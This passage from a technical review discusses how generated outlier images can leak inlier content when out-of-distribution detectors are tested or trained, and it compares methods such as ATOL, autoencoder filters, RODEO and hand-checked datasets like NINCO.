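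People recognised a digit in 90% of Sinvad's house-number images, excluding those on which two reviewers disagreed. But only 9% of the recognisable images still showed the original five. In the rest, the search had turned the five into another digit, so the reported error was not a misclassified five and may have been a correct prediction. Another tool that uses a generative model kept the original digit in 46% of cases. On handwritten digits, the two tools kept it in 58% and 54% of cases.

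If five were the outlier class and the other digits the inliers, every image that had changed into another digit would be a leaked inlier. The experiment shows that a search can cross a class boundary while keeping the image realistic, which makes leaked inliers hard to notice. However, it didn't test outlier detectors, and changing one digit into another is easier than turning a house number into a cat.

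### Leakage in training outliers

The same problem affects developers who train a detector on generated outliers, because leaked inliers train it to reject ordinary inputs. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, call this mistaken OOD generation. They found that FPR95 rose as the share of training outliers with inlier content increased. They blame the usual practice of training a generator on inliers and then selecting outputs that seem unlike them, because this selection is error-prone. Lee and colleagues and Vernekar and colleagues both follow this practice.

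Their own method, ATOL, doesn't try to remove the mistakes. It invents a separate detection problem in which the labels are correct by construction:

1. Choose two regions of the latent space that don't overlap.
2. Call everything generated from one region an artificial inlier, and everything from the other an artificial outlier.
3. Adjust the generator so that codes far apart produce images far apart, which helps to keep the two groups of images separate.
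4. Train the detector to separate the groups, while also training it to give artificial inliers the same internal features as real inliers.

If the last step succeeds, the detector treats real and artificial inliers alike, so anything it learned to separate from the artificial inliers is also separate from the real ones. This holds even if an artificial outlier looks like a horse.

With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, ATOL's average FPR95 over six outlier datasets was 14.7%, compared with 26.7% for the method of Vernekar and colleagues and 55.6% for that of Lee and colleagues. ATOL depends heavily on keeping the groups apart, since its FPR95 rose to 41.1% without the adjustment that preserves distances and to 87.6% when the two latent regions could overlap. It still worked with a generator whose parameters were random (20.8%), so its artificial outliers don't have to be realistic.

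An evaluator can't solve the problem the same way, because a test has to use the real inliers and a detector that is already fixed. Zheng and colleagues can choose what counts as an inlier in their artificial problem because they can train the detector to match. Distance preservation could still help an evaluator who knows the codes of some inliers. In the linear example, the decoder preserves distances exactly, so leaving out all codes within 0.5 of (0, 0) removes every inlier and nothing else. In a deep network, the adjustment only encourages distance preservation on average, and a generator trained on house numbers may have no code for a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the evaluator couldn't exclude the codes near it.

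### Precision and recall

Researchers who study generative models use two measures, precision and recall, that come close to describing the trade-off. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones. A generator that produces one perfect house number again and again has high precision and very low recall. (Recall for a detector is a different quantity, the share of outliers that it flags.)

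A common way to estimate the range of the real images is to compute features for each one and draw a ball around it that reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. The union of these balls is the estimated range. Precision is the fraction of generated images that lie inside at least one ball. Recall is the fraction of real images that lie inside at least one ball when the balls are drawn around the generated images instead.

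For test outliers, it would be most useful to define precision as the share of outputs that are genuine outliers (1 − c) and recall as the share of relevant outliers that the generator can produce. Suppose the relevant outliers in the linear example are all those in the box from 0 to 2, which have a total area of 3.80. The triangle has 100% precision and 53% recall, while the full box has 95% precision and 100% recall. The trade-off arises only because the evaluator doesn't know where to cut the box, since cutting off the corner gives 100% precision and 99% recall.

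Unlike these, the standard measures compare a generator with its training data, so an output outside the range of the known outliers lowers precision whether it is an inlier or a valid new outlier. In the linear example, (0.6, 0.6, 1) is an outlier and (0.1, 0.1, 1) is an inlier, but both are far from all three known outliers. An evaluator who chose the generator with the highest standard precision would tend to choose one that stays close to known outliers.

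Using inliers instead of known outliers as the reference set gives a rough estimate of leakage, because a generated outlier should fall outside all the balls around the inliers. The estimate depends on the features, and a ball around an isolated inlier may be wide enough to contain genuine outliers. It is also an average, so it can miss rare inliers. If one generated image in a million is an inlier, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none, though a search might still find one.

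### Narrower latent domains

Restricting the latent domain is the simplest remedy. With GANs, people often move codes towards the average code, which usually raises precision and lowers recall. For outliers, this can increase leakage. In the earlier example with one-number codes, the known outliers' average code is 0, which decodes to an inlier. Staying close to individual outliers is safer, but it gives up most of the new combinations that made the generator worth training.

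Choosing known outliers that are very unlike the inliers also reduces leakage, but it can weaken the detector. Mirzaei and colleagues replaced the Tiny ImageNet outliers used to train two detectors, ALOE and ATD, with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise. Both detectors became worse at telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, particularly when an attacker altered the images. Zhang and colleagues found that some Tiny ImageNet images overlap with CIFAR-10's classes, so Tiny ImageNet carries a greater risk of leakage than the replacements.

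The 17 "unit tests" from Bitterwolf and colleagues, which include plain black, white and grey images, are an extreme case of safe outliers. None of the images can be mistaken for an ImageNet photograph, so leakage isn't a concern. They suggest that a detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Several methods that did well on photographs failed, including the Mahalanobis method, which failed more than one test with at least 21 of the 26 networks they tried. These failures matter because a camera fault could easily produce a black image, but the tests don't measure whether a detector can tell a fur seal from a sea lion.

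### Rejecting suspected inliers

An evaluator could instead keep the wide latent domain and use a second model to discard suspected inliers, as the 2021 version of EvG apparently did. But the second model is itself an outlier detector, so if it makes the same mistakes as the detector under test, it will discard the outliers that would have revealed those mistakes.

This kind of filter can make a detector look much better than it is, the opposite of the effect of leakage. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 20 out of 1,000 outliers, an error rate of 2%. The filter wrongly discards 90% of those 20, because the same images are difficult for both, and 5% of the other 980. That leaves 2 of the 20 and 931 of the others, so the detector's measured error rate is 0.2%.

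Real detectors do find the same outliers difficult. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis method with two networks, a vision transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNext. Both versions often mistook photographs of Galápagos fur seals for ImageNet's sea lions. The transformer version accepted 98% of the seals as in-distribution, so a filter based on it would discard nearly all of them from a test of the ConvNext version. Both versions also accepted many photographs of doughnuts, which they took for bagels.

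A filter can do better if it has information that the detector lacks. A transformer trained on about 21,000 ImageNet classes, including fur seals, classified 92% of the same seals correctly. But such a filter works only where someone has already collected and labelled the relevant outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that people have to check the images, because an automatic filter for difficult outliers would have to solve the problem that the test is meant to pose.

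Even a filter with independent errors may not be accurate enough for a search. Suppose 10% of a generator's images are inliers, and a filter removes 95% of the inliers and 5% of the outliers. About 0.6% of the remaining images are then inliers, which is tolerable in a random sample. But a batch of 2,000 independent images that pass the filter would contain about 12 inliers, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.09 after a search over that batch.

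### Automatic filters compared with people

Riccio and Tonella measured how well two existing filters, DAIV and SelfOracle, agree with people about which images from the five tools are invalid. An image is invalid if it shows nothing the classifier was built to recognise. Both filters use a variational autoencoder trained on the classifier's training data and treat poor reconstruction as a sign that an image is invalid. The ground truth came from 220 people on a crowdsourcing site. Two of them judged each image, and the researchers dropped images on which the two disagreed.

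The filters agreed with people about 78% of the time. But the two kinds of error matter differently for someone testing an outlier detector, who would keep the invalid images, whereas Riccio and Tonella wanted to keep the valid ones. Their counts are enough to calculate how well the filters would have picked out the invalid images.

| | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid images that the filter found, out of 95 | 40 | 29 |
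| Valid images that it wrongly called invalid, out of 819 | 216 | 107 |
| Share of its supposed outliers that were valid | 84% | 79% |

About 90% of all the images were valid, so keeping only what the filters rejected would have barely reduced leakage. With ImageNet, both filters accepted every image, including the few that people thought showed no real object. Riccio and Tonella suggest that an autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns enough low-level features to reconstruct almost anything.

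This comparison is somewhat harsh on the filters. The tools weren't meant to produce outliers, so there were few to find. Many of the wrongly rejected images were digits on a grey background or in an unusual style. People still recognised them, so they are inliers under the definition by content, but the training data contained nothing similar, and someone who defines outliers by density might call them outliers.

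Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) introduced DAIV in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* and used it to estimate that 42% of the tests from three existing tools were invalid. The comparison with human reviewers suggests that this estimate is too high. Reviewers agreed on 99 handwritten digits from DLFuzz, one of those tools, and recognised all of them, but DAIV rejected 59.

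Dola and colleagues' method of setting the threshold would also cause trouble with outliers that resemble the inliers. They choose the value that best separates the training data from a deliberately different dataset, such as CIFAR-10 photographs when the training data is house numbers. That value can fall anywhere in the gap between two very different groups, so there is no reason to expect it to separate similar ones, such as wolves and dogs.

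The choice of model can be an even bigger problem. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder reconstructed house numbers better than CIFAR-10 photographs, so if it were used as a filter, it would discard most house numbers as inliers.

### Filtering by name

RODEO relies less on a detector's judgement to make outliers. Mirzaei and colleagues start with the names of the inlier classes and use a language model of word meanings to find related words, such as "nail" for "screw". They use CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, to drop words that are too close in meaning to an inlier class. A diffusion model guided by CLIP then changes a noisy inlier image until it matches the new word. Finally, a second CLIP threshold removes images that still match the inliers.

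The method is meant for training detectors, but an evaluator could generate test images the same way. There would be a reason to think each image is an outlier, because the generator was meant to produce, for example, a nail. The word filter can also catch overlapping classes, such as hayfields and hay, before any images are generated. It can't prevent a screw from appearing beside the nail, so the image filter is still needed to find those cases.

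RODEO also uses phrases for damaged objects, such as "broken screw". A broken screw is an outlier in a factory that inspects screws, but it is still a screw to a classifier that sorts pictures of objects, so a detector that accepts it there is correct. An evaluator would have to choose phrases that suit the detector's task.

The method uses CLIP to identify words that are too similar, guide image generation and filter the results, so CLIP's blind spots affect the whole process. EXOE and PLP, two of the detectors that Mirzaei and colleagues compare with their own, are also built on CLIP. A test set filtered by CLIP would probably contain few of the outliers that these detectors miss.

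### Checking by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues built the NINCO dataset by checking every image themselves. They used dictionary definitions and biological classifications to decide whether each candidate class overlapped with an ImageNet class. They then looked at each photograph next to a classifier's top five predictions, which helped them remember the 1,000 classes. They removed ambiguous images and any that contained even part of an ImageNet object, which left 5,879 images in 64 classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses NINCO, together with ImageNet-OOD, another manually curated set with 31,807 images.

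Inspecting a random sample of a generator's output is not enough to rule out inliers. If a reviewer looks at n images and finds no inliers, up to about 3/n of the output could still be inliers (with 95% confidence). After 400 clean images, that limit is 0.75%, and at that rate a batch of 2,000 would contain about 15 inliers. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean images.

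Checking the images that the search found takes much less work. EvG ends with 5,000 images for each detector and generator, which one person could check in about seven hours at five seconds each. MinRank requires even less work because the reviewer can start with the lowest-scoring image and stop at the first genuine outlier.

This works only if the search keeps more than one image per chain. Otherwise, when a chain ends at an inlier, any serious failure it passed through earlier is lost. It also becomes slow when the detector is good. With a leakage of 0.1%, a perfect detector would rank about 2,000 inliers below the first outlier in each run.

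People don't always agree either, especially about small images. In Riccio and Tonella's study, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 68% and 76% of the altered house numbers, depending on the tool. These images were 32 by 32 pixels, the same size as CIFAR-10's. Pairs agreed on half of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, which were larger but often incoherent.

### Would EvG work for CIFAR-100?

Leakage was probably not a serious problem in EvG's experiments, because neither house numbers nor faces resemble any CIFAR-10 class. Yoon and colleagues also suggest using the method for audio anomalies and robot collisions, where leakage would be harder to avoid. A recording of a faulty machine is mostly the sound of the machine working normally. If a generator made the fault too faint, the recording would be an inlier, as is the case with industrial defects.

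CIFAR-100 is the obvious next test for images, because detectors do much worse on it than on house numbers. It shares no classes with CIFAR-10, but its wolves, leopards, buses and pickup trucks resemble CIFAR-10's dogs, cats and trucks. Some of its images may also contain inliers incidentally, such as a car in a picture of a road.

A single GAN trained on all 100 classes would add more inliers. If its latent domain is connected, a continuous path of images connects any bus to any pickup truck, and some of the vehicles along the way could be ordinary trucks. Even if these are very rare in random samples, the search would move towards them because a good detector would give them low scores, and about one inlier in a million images is enough to ruin MinRank. Nobody appears to have measured how often such a GAN produces CIFAR-10 classes. Without that figure or a manual check of the results, a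 low MinRank on CIFAR-100 would be impossible to interpret.

The evaluator could leave out the animals and vehicles and train the GAN on classes such as furniture, fruit and flowers. That would make leakage much less likely, but it would remove the outliers that make CIFAR-100 a hard test. Training a separate GAN on each class would keep both buses and pickup trucks in the test while preventing images that fall between the two. But each class has only 500 training images, so a GAN might copy them, and a GAN trained on wolves could still generate an image that looks like a husky.

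There may be no right answer to whether an image halfway between a wolf and a husky is an outlier. CIFAR-10's collectors might have accepted it as a dog, and at 32 by 32 pixels two reviewers could easily disagree. An evaluator could discard such images, as Bitterwolf and colleagues did with ambiguous photographs. The remaining outliers would be reliable, but they wouldn't test the detector on the images where dogs and wolves are hardest to tell apart.
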